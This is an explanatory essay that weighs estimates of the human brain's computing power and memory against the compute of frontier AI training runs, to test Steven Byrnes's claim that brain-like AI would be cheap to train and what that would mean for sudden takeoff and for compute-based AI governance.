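# How much computing power brain-like AI would need, and what follows for the speed of AI progress and for governance

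## What does the claim that brain-like AI would need little compute say?

According to Wang (2026), *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, the human brain perceives, remembers, learns and thinks on about 20 watts of power, and it remains unclear why it works so efficiently. The largest AI training runs use over 100 megawatts, more than five million times as much, and the power per run has grown about 2.2-fold a year, according to *Power demands of frontier AI training* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

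Brain-like AI is AI whose learning algorithm works on the same principles as the human brain's, without simulating the brain's cells. It does not exist yet. Some researchers expect that training it will take so little computing power ("compute") that a small group could do it with ordinary equipment. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the fullest recent case for this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). If Byrnes is right, very powerful AI could arrive with almost no warning, and governments that monitor giant data centres would be looking in the wrong place.

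### Units and yardsticks

Today's AI models consist mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model many examples and adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The amount of work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and is often confused with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine does each second. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about six if it is also learning from that token, because the computer must also work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from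 about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Two chips make handy yardsticks. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for expensive gaming PCs, does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the figure that Byrnes uses in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, does about 10¹⁵ when it works with low-precision numbers. (The RTX 4090 also goes faster on low-precision numbers, so the real gap between the two is smaller than twelvefold.)

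GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A single H100 running at full speed would take more than 600 years to do that much computation, and a single RTX 4090 more than 7,000. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At full speed, that centre could repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over eight days, but it would take longer in practice because chips never sustain their top speed.

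### Energy, data and compute

People who call the brain efficient may mean any of three things.

The simplest version of the claim is about energy efficiency. A brain that runs at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a 2023 paper. A training run that draws 100 megawatts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in about two minutes.

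Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that language models train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, whereas people need only one lifetime's worth.

Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach that level. It can differ between algorithms even on identical chips. *Foom & Doom 1* cites a 2020 study of language models in which the same amount of computation produced different levels of performance in the transformer, the design behind today's systems, and the LSTM, an older design.

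An advantage in one of these need not bring an advantage in another. The brain's low energy use, for example, might not carry over to a copy of its algorithm. The brain stores information and computes with it in the same place, the synapse, while a graphics chip has to fetch its numbers from separate memory. If this kind of hardware difference explains the brain's low power use, a programmer who copied its algorithm onto ordinary chips would get none of the saving. Losing that saving would not matter much, though. In a discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calculates that a chip that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, well below a minimum wage.

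Learning from less data can take more compute, because a learner can get more out of each example by doing more work on it. One reader in the same discussion suggested that the brain does this. On that view, the brain resembles a very large model trained on very little data, since an animal can maintain many synapses easily but gains experience slowly. AI companies have had plenty of text but limited memory on their chips, so they have trained smaller models on more data.

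Byrnes's own figures show how much the brain's efficiency can differ between these measures. If the cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it handles language and abstract concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then a thought uses 3 × 10¹² operations. One pass through GPT-3, including the learning step, uses a tenth as many by Byrnes's count, or about a third as many by the rule of thumb above. These very loose comparisons suggest that the brain does somewhat less thinking per operation than GPT-3, though it is far more efficient with energy and data. The argument that training would need little compute has to rest on compute efficiency in learning, which neither the brain's 20-watt power use nor its single lifetime of experience can establish alone.

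### The argument in seven steps

Pieced together from Byrnes's two essays, the argument runs like this:

1. The human brain performs a modest amount of computation, no more than about one graphics card can. (Empirical.)
2. Its ability to learn comes from an algorithm that people can find and write down as a program. (Empirical, though only finding the algorithm would settle it.)
3. Silicon chips can run that algorithm efficiently. (Empirical.)
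4. So training general AI, meaning AI that can work out how to do any cognitive task a capable human can, would be cheap. (An inference, with a further empirical assumption inside it.)
5. So takeoff would be sudden. Takeoff is the passage from AI of limited effect to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially every cognitive domain. (A forecast.)
6. So a great many actors could train such a system. (A forecast.)
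7. So rules that work by counting computation would fail. (A conclusion about policy.)

For the first step Byrnes takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a generous upper bound on the brain, a number that other researchers dispute.

The second step rests on biology. The genome is small, so whatever it specifies about the brain's learning method must be fairly compact. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, looks much the same throughout, which Byrnes interprets as one learning algorithm applied many times. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and humans used a single brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved to do. This evidence makes a compact algorithm plausible, but it is a weaker guide to how soon anyone will find one. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that decades of well-funded work have failed to do so.

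The third step rests on an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Byrnes thinks that estimates based on simulating neurons make the mistake of assuming the second method. The reader quoted earlier pointed out in response that only a small fraction of the brain's connections are active at any moment, whereas graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only on dense blocks of numbers. The reader estimated that running a brain model on such chips would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. An algorithm redesigned for the chip might avoid much of this inefficiency, but nobody knows because nobody has the algorithm.

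Step four makes the extra assumption that one lifetime of learning is a fair measure of the compute needed to train brain-like AI. This would be wrong if evolution had already done most of the learning. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the compute of one further year of that engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes quotes an estimate by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, probably extrapolated from language models, that the same ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, but suggests that it comes from the algorithms being different. If brain-like AI had the ratio of a language model, it could run on a gaming PC and still need an enormous data centre to train.

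Even then, step six might still partly hold. Byrnes expects that someone would eventually leak the parameters of any trained system, after which many people could run and modify it without training one from scratch.

Step five does not follow from low compute requirements alone, since researchers might reach the low-compute version slowly, through a long series of versions that need much more. Byrnes adds a separate guess that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will lie between the first impressive brain-like system and superintelligence. Step six holds only if the method becomes public or is at least easy to rediscover. Step seven follows fairly directly from step six, at least for rules that apply only above some large amount of training compute.

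### From Moravec to Byrnes

The question of how much hardware AI needs is about as old as the field. In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. His student Hans Moravec thought the machines were far too weak. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how the estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose from 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last figure came from comparing the retina with computer-vision programs and scaling up to the whole brain by volume.

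Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines of that power would appear in the 2020s. The hardware forecast was very good, since the RTX 4090 comes within a fifth of the target. But the card's arrival did not produce a human-like mind. Either the estimate was too low or, as McCarthy would have said, the theory is missing, and Byrnes's argument depends on the second explanation. Moravec also allowed for training to take more computing power than running. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every machine.

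Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a much lower estimate. In December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that a mind of roughly human power could run on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe of 1996. Yudkowsky reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain especially well and that neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second, must force it to use wasteful methods. Yudkowsky called this suggestion "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". The debate was published in one volume with Yudkowsky's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*.

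When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines a few deep insights of its own with published work and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Asked in effect how many insights were still missing, he guessed about ten. Hanson replied that minds are powerful mainly because of what they contain, much as New York is a great city because of everything in it and not because of its street plan. He argued that a better-designed mind that starts out knowing almost nothing would therefore stay far behind the rest of the world. This disagreement is about step two, and it remains unresolved.

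The next decade seemed to count against Yudkowsky's side. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, a later scoring of the debate, points out that the compute used in machine-learning training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and that this growth was nearly always central to the improvement in results. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been very surprised. One commenter answered that researchers in 2008 could have got a long way with today's algorithms on the hardware of the time. Both points can be true, because the argument for brain-like AI is about an algorithm that people have not found, and the record only shows how much compute AI needed with the ones they had.

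Byrnes revived the basement scenario in June 2025 with two changes. In this version, takeoff can be sudden without the AI rewriting itself. Byrnes also thinks well of the brain's design, which Yudkowsky considered poor. In Byrnes's view, the brain has a learning algorithm that AI lacks, and large language models compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering. In the 2026 interview with Liron, Byrnes admitted being somewhat surprised by how much language models could do and withdrew an earlier prediction that they would plateau, but still expected a different kind of AI to overtake them.

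*Foom & Doom 1* claims that human-level AI running at human speed will need something like one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip), both to train from scratch and to run. Byrnes calls this a guess based on opinions about what the brain computes, and doesn't defend it there. Instead, Byrnes refers readers to a 2023 essay that argues mainly for a narrower claim. The essay gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could *run* an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method became widely known. It gives no probability for training. The first doubt it lists is that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it with brute force.

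Byrnes also states the guess as a thousand times less training compute than language models were using in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s would finish that in a little over three weeks, close to the "couple weeks" that Byrnes expects in practice. One RTX 4090 would need more than seven years, whereas Byrnes speaks of many months, so the gaming-card version of the guess assumes roughly ten times less training compute than the thousandfold version. The difference hardly matters for governance, because Byrnes thinks ten H100s are also cheap, widely available and almost impossible to track.

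## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Researchers can only estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything a brain does. They cannot measure the brain's own FLOP/s, because neurons do not perform floating-point operations. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four estimation methods. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one H100 performs, is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

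Studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough, but a cleverer design might need less. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning whether 50,000 would be. The estimates also make the large assumption that the computer has all the memory it needs and can read it fast enough.

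### Counting spikes

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, a spike, down a branching fibre. Each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where the spike makes another neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The method that Carlsmith trusts most, the mechanistic method, counts these events:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and most estimates give them 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so the first number is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

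Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Several older estimates used about 100, a rate some neurons can exceed, but spikes take too much energy for the brain to sustain that as an average. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may overstate the average because they tend to pick up active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

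The third number is the most speculative. If the only effect of a spike that matters is a fixed change in the next neuron's voltage, one addition is enough to model it. The addition can be imprecise, since most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer. But the effect of a spike also rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP for modeling that. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP, to cover other possible complications.

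The low choices give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high ones give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. How much computation this requires depends on how much biological detail the model includes. The simple rule that artificial neural networks use, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think they are more than is needed.

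Several experts told Carlsmith that learning would roughly double the computation needed, by analogy with artificial neural networks. The brain's energy use is loosely consistent with this, since ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. Other processes, such as chemicals diffusing between cells, are mostly slower or less precise than spikes, so Carlsmith doubts that they add much. The overall range stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

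### Could each neuron be doing much more?

This count includes no computation for idle synapses. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, this takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, even at one FLOP per update.

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, are another reason to suspect that the count is too low. They can combine signals in complicated ways before those signals reach the cell body. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the effects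 of these receptors from the neuron model, one hidden layer was enough.

That total is probably too high. It treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, but only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are small cells with few synapses. Counting only the cortex would reduce the total to about 3 × 10²⁰. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought a smaller network might do the same job. In addition, how hard something is to predict is a poor measure of how much useful computation it does. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed the more direct test of teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

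Another argument is that dendrites cannot add much computation because they form a tree, so the number of places where signals combine cannot exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each more complicated operation takes 10. The neuron takes 1,010 FLOP if it simply adds up its inputs and decides whether to fire, and 1,120 if ten branches each process 100 inputs first. But the increase is this small only if the computer can skip a branch while nothing is happening there. If it has to recompute each branch every millisecond, dendrites could multiply the computation required by a hundred or more.

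People also disagree about how much computation learning requires while synapses are not changing. David Dalrymple, one of the experts whom Carlsmith interviewed, later argued in an exchange with Byrnes for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. Dalrymple assumes that each small compartment of a neuron has about ten interacting chemical and electrical variables, all changing about a hundred times a second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Dalrymple's estimate would be much lower for a brain that only had to use what it already knew. The usual reply is that learning is slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appeared or vanished over two weeks. But Carlsmith concedes that a synapse that rarely changes might still have to keep track of a great deal to determine when it should change. Since brain-like AI would have to learn as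 it goes, this seems the strongest reason to take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s seriously.

### Three cross-checks

The functional method starts with a task that both brains and machines can do, and scales up from the computation the machine needs to an estimate for the whole brain. Moravec used this method to estimate 10¹⁴ operations a second. He put the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second, based on a million optic-nerve fibres, each updating ten times a second, with 100 calculations per update to detect an edge or a movement. Neuroscientists have since found that the retina does more than detect edges and movements. For instance, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes need something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

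The brain is between a thousand and a million times as big as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, and scaling up the newer networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight because nobody has shown that doing what the retina does requires networks that large.

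The same method can be applied, loosely, to the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise around ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times the computation. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith likens the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and acknowledges that the inputs are invented.

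The limit method uses Landauer's principle from physics, according to which erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, or roughly 10²¹ operations on 8-bit numbers. In theory a computer could do more operations than this on the same power, because it can do complicated work while erasing very few bits. The brain probably performs far fewer than 10²¹ operations a second. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions that a typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the basic unit of heat in Landauer's formula. Much of that energy just moves a signal from one place to another, which involves no computation.

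The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020) gives two examples without endorsing either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the brain's communication is no better than that of the V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts treats each spike that crosses a synapse as one step through a network. Eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step they could take per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

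These checks hardly narrow the range. They make the very highest numbers look unlikely, but they leave the choice between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ open.

### Why Byrnes goes lower

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from the spike count and revises it downwards. Byrnes prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, having traced the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the big cells of the cortex. Byrnes keeps the firing rate at 0.1 to 1 per second, but thinks 0.1 is the better guess. Byrnes also thinks one FLOP per spike is ample, citing a model in which dendrites mostly do simple AND and OR operations. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 1, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Byrnes uses the top of that range.

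So far, Byrnes and Carlsmith disagree only modestly, with preferred figures about a factor of ten apart. But Byrnes also thinks that writing the brain's algorithm directly for a chip, rather than simulating neurons, would save a further factor of perhaps 100, and openly says that this number has no justification. The 10¹⁴ estimate doesn't include this saving, which is why Byrnes calls it a very conservative upper bound. Taken at face value, the saving would put the true requirement at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop could manage.

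Byrnes has since added a video-game analogy to the one about pocket calculators. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a PC struggled to make the program run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine, a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less faithful programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. A still more detailed program, which simulates every transistor of very old arcade machines, could not run *Pong*, a game from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer available in 2011.

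Carlsmith makes the same point with a modern chip. The V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second. A neuroscientist who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The correct figure is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

So counting parts can give a badly wrong estimate, but none of these examples gives the ratio for a brain. A chip needs thousands of transistors to multiply two numbers because each transistor is only a switch. Nobody knows whether the brain needs a similar number of neurons for each useful step. There is some evidence that it does, since the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten independent patterns, so much of it may be redundant. On the other hand, one FLOP per spike is already a very crude summary of what happens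 at a synapse, so an estimate based on it may already include some of the saving. The people who wrote fast console emulators also knew what the console's chips were for, and we know much less about what the brain's parts do.

The brain also does some computation that an AI could do without. Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, exists mainly to make up for slow nerve signals. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, but leaving it out would save less computation than that share implies, because it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy.

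Most other estimates are higher than Byrnes's. One reader who spent several months on the question, using different sources from Carlsmith's, also arrived at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. When Byrnes wrote the essay in early 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes wonders whether those forecasters were imagining a larger version of existing language models, in which case their forecast is weak evidence about how much computation the brain performs.

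### Memory

A computer must also store the model and read it quickly, and there is far more disagreement about this. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte, a brain-sized model fills 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 1,250 of them just to hold the model. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, the synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step.

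Byrnes thinks that counting synapses is the wrong approach, and originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and would still hold a hundred times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person would therefore hold about 1 gigabyte of that kind of knowledge. That knowledge takes up perhaps a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also store about 10 gigabytes, and that rate seems high to Byrnes.

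This works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which looks very wasteful. Byrnes attributes this to synapses doing calculations as well as storing information. If one fact is needed for a thousand different calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately, while a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

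In June 2024, Byrnes corrected the estimate to about 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The plain text of those books would compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek could also learn phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows how much visual detail he kept.

The second correction was to distinguish the useful information a brain stores from the capacity it needs to learn, which Byrnes had confused. For example, a huge language model trained on a single word has enormous capacity but almost no useful information. Byrnes now suspects that the brain uses its spare capacity to hold a huge number of weak hunches about the world, nearly all wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why AI developers often get better results by training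 a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. It also means that how much an adult knows may be a poor guide to the memory needed to learn it.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, matters as much as memory size. The RTX 4090 fetches about 10¹² bytes a second, so it could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, which Byrnes judged to be plenty for thinking at human speed. With 100 gigabytes, the rate falls to ten times a second, and the data no longer fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes stands by the original odds for a single gaming card and regards the change as within the margin for error. A program may not have to read all the data each time. People often need a hint before they recall something, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until a related thought triggers them. Still, the correction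 makes the one-card version of the claim look optimistic. Ten H100s, with 800 gigabytes in total, would have more than enough memory.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that memory would raise the number of GPUs needed for training to about 1,000. A modern GPU can do roughly a thousand low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it runs at full speed only if it uses each number it fetches many times, for instance by serving many users at once. A GPU running a single mind that thinks one thought at a time would have little opportunity for such reuse. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take 100 RTX 4090s even if they had enough memory to store the model.

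On Cannell's account, the thousand GPUs could run about a thousand copies of the same mind, because each number they fetched from memory could be used for all the copies. That would still average about one GPU per copy, but a single GPU could not run a copy by itself.

Byrnes replies that a program could store the brain's knowledge far more compactly than synapses do. Cannell answers, as Byrnes understands it, that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. For example, a three-dimensional scene can be stored in a small neural network, but the computer then has to run the entire network to find the colour of a single point. A bulkier format lets it look the point up almost directly. Byrnes doubts that the brain uses so many synapses to save computation, since by Byrnes's rough comparison it does no more thinking per operation than the fairly compact GPT-3. Cannell also finds it implausible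 that GPT-3 knows a hundred times as much as a person, given how much more capable people are. Byrnes thinks that extra ability lies in working out unfamiliar things and has little to do with stored knowledge.

Byrnes lowered the odds for the gaming card slightly after hearing these objections, and now lists memory bandwidth as one reason the claim could be wrong. The outcome depends largely on whether an AI could keep learning from a compressed store. Byrnes guesses that the faint hunches matter for less than 1% of the brain's activity, so the program could ignore them the rest of the time. If that guess is wrong, the AI would need hardware closer to Cannell's thousand GPUs than to a gaming PC.

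### Values for later use

The table gives three values for the brain's FLOP/s. The low value is Byrnes's figure rather than the bottom of Carlsmith's range, because the case that brain-like AI would need little computing power relies on it. The middle value is Carlsmith's best guess. The high value is the top of the range from counting spikes, and Dalrymple's estimate happens to match it, but research on dendrites could support a higher one. The last column considers only arithmetic speed. Storing one byte per synapse would require more than a thousand H100s in all three cases.

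| Value | FLOP/s | One calculation that gives it | H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP | 0.1 |
| Middle | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 FLOP | 1 |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP | 100 |

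## How does a human lifetime of learning compare with a frontier training run?

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle value in the last section's table, therefore does

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

between birth and adulthood. This total is its lifetime compute. The low value of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives 10²³ FLOP, and the high value of 10¹⁷ gives 10²⁶.

Thirty years is a generous estimate of how long a person takes to grow up. Counting only the first 20 years would cut each total by a third, and leaving out sleep would cut the remainder by a third, although the brain probably does some of its learning during sleep. Both corrections are small compared with the thousandfold disagreement between estimates of the brain's speed.

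### The largest training runs

The largest AI training runs have now passed all three totals. Training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP in 2019, which equals the low total. The largest runs passed the middle total between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the high total in February 2025 with Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

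By late 2026, OpenAI had probably surpassed the training run for Grok 4, the largest known as of July 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for GPT-6 Astra, about fifty million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018.

The last three columns of the table convert each run into human lifetimes.

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes (low value) | Lifetimes (middle value) | Lifetimes (high value) |
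|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10²³ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4, mostly 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 | 500 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9,000 | 900 | 9 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 1,000 | under 100 | under 1 |

The last row comes from a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. (California's AI law SB 53 uses the same number as a threshold.) Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies' models may well have taken more.

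On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. It does not apply to every model. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next big model will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If the high value is right, growing up takes about as much computation as training a leading AI model, or more. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the brain learns with unusually little computation. The brain has a large advantage only if the low or middle value is right.

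All these totals count the final training run and leave out the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more once the experiments are included. Lifetime compute similarly leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the learner's design.

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, it takes a little over four years to grow from the low value for a lifetime to the high one. The hardware for a lifetime-sized run is no longer scarce. One data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Twenty of those runs use as much compute as 400 lifetimes at the middle value, or about one lifetime every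 two hours.

### Cotra's lifetime anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when we might see transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the training compute it would need in several ways, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP derived above. Cotra multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, giving a central estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP, because she expected machines to be less efficient than brains. She gave this anchor 5% of the weight in her forecast.

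Part of the case for the factor of 1,000 was that many AI models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Cotra also compared technology with biology, drawing on a brief investigation by Paul Christiano. He found that human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to operate as their natural counterparts, and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Running a mind is a bit like operating a machine and training one is a bit like making it, and the two ranges meet at 1,000.

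Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need. In Byrnes's analogy, a computer that matches the brain draws 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times as much as the brain does. It would be a mistake to raise that to 200 megawatts because machines are generally a thousand times less efficient than living things, since the 200 kilowatts is already the machine's consumption. An H100 does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 700 watts, far less than in the analogy, but the logic is the same.

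This seems right about the comparison with biology, but it doesn't answer the point about data. Carlsmith's figure assumes that the computer has the right software, so it makes no allowance for a worse way of learning. Byrnes deals with this by assuming that the AI will learn as brains do, and so should need about as much data. The essay openly takes for granted that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, and that people will eventually work it out. Cotra had explicitly set that possibility aside and was estimating what deep learning would need, so a factor of 1,000 could be reasonable for her question and far too high for Byrnes's.

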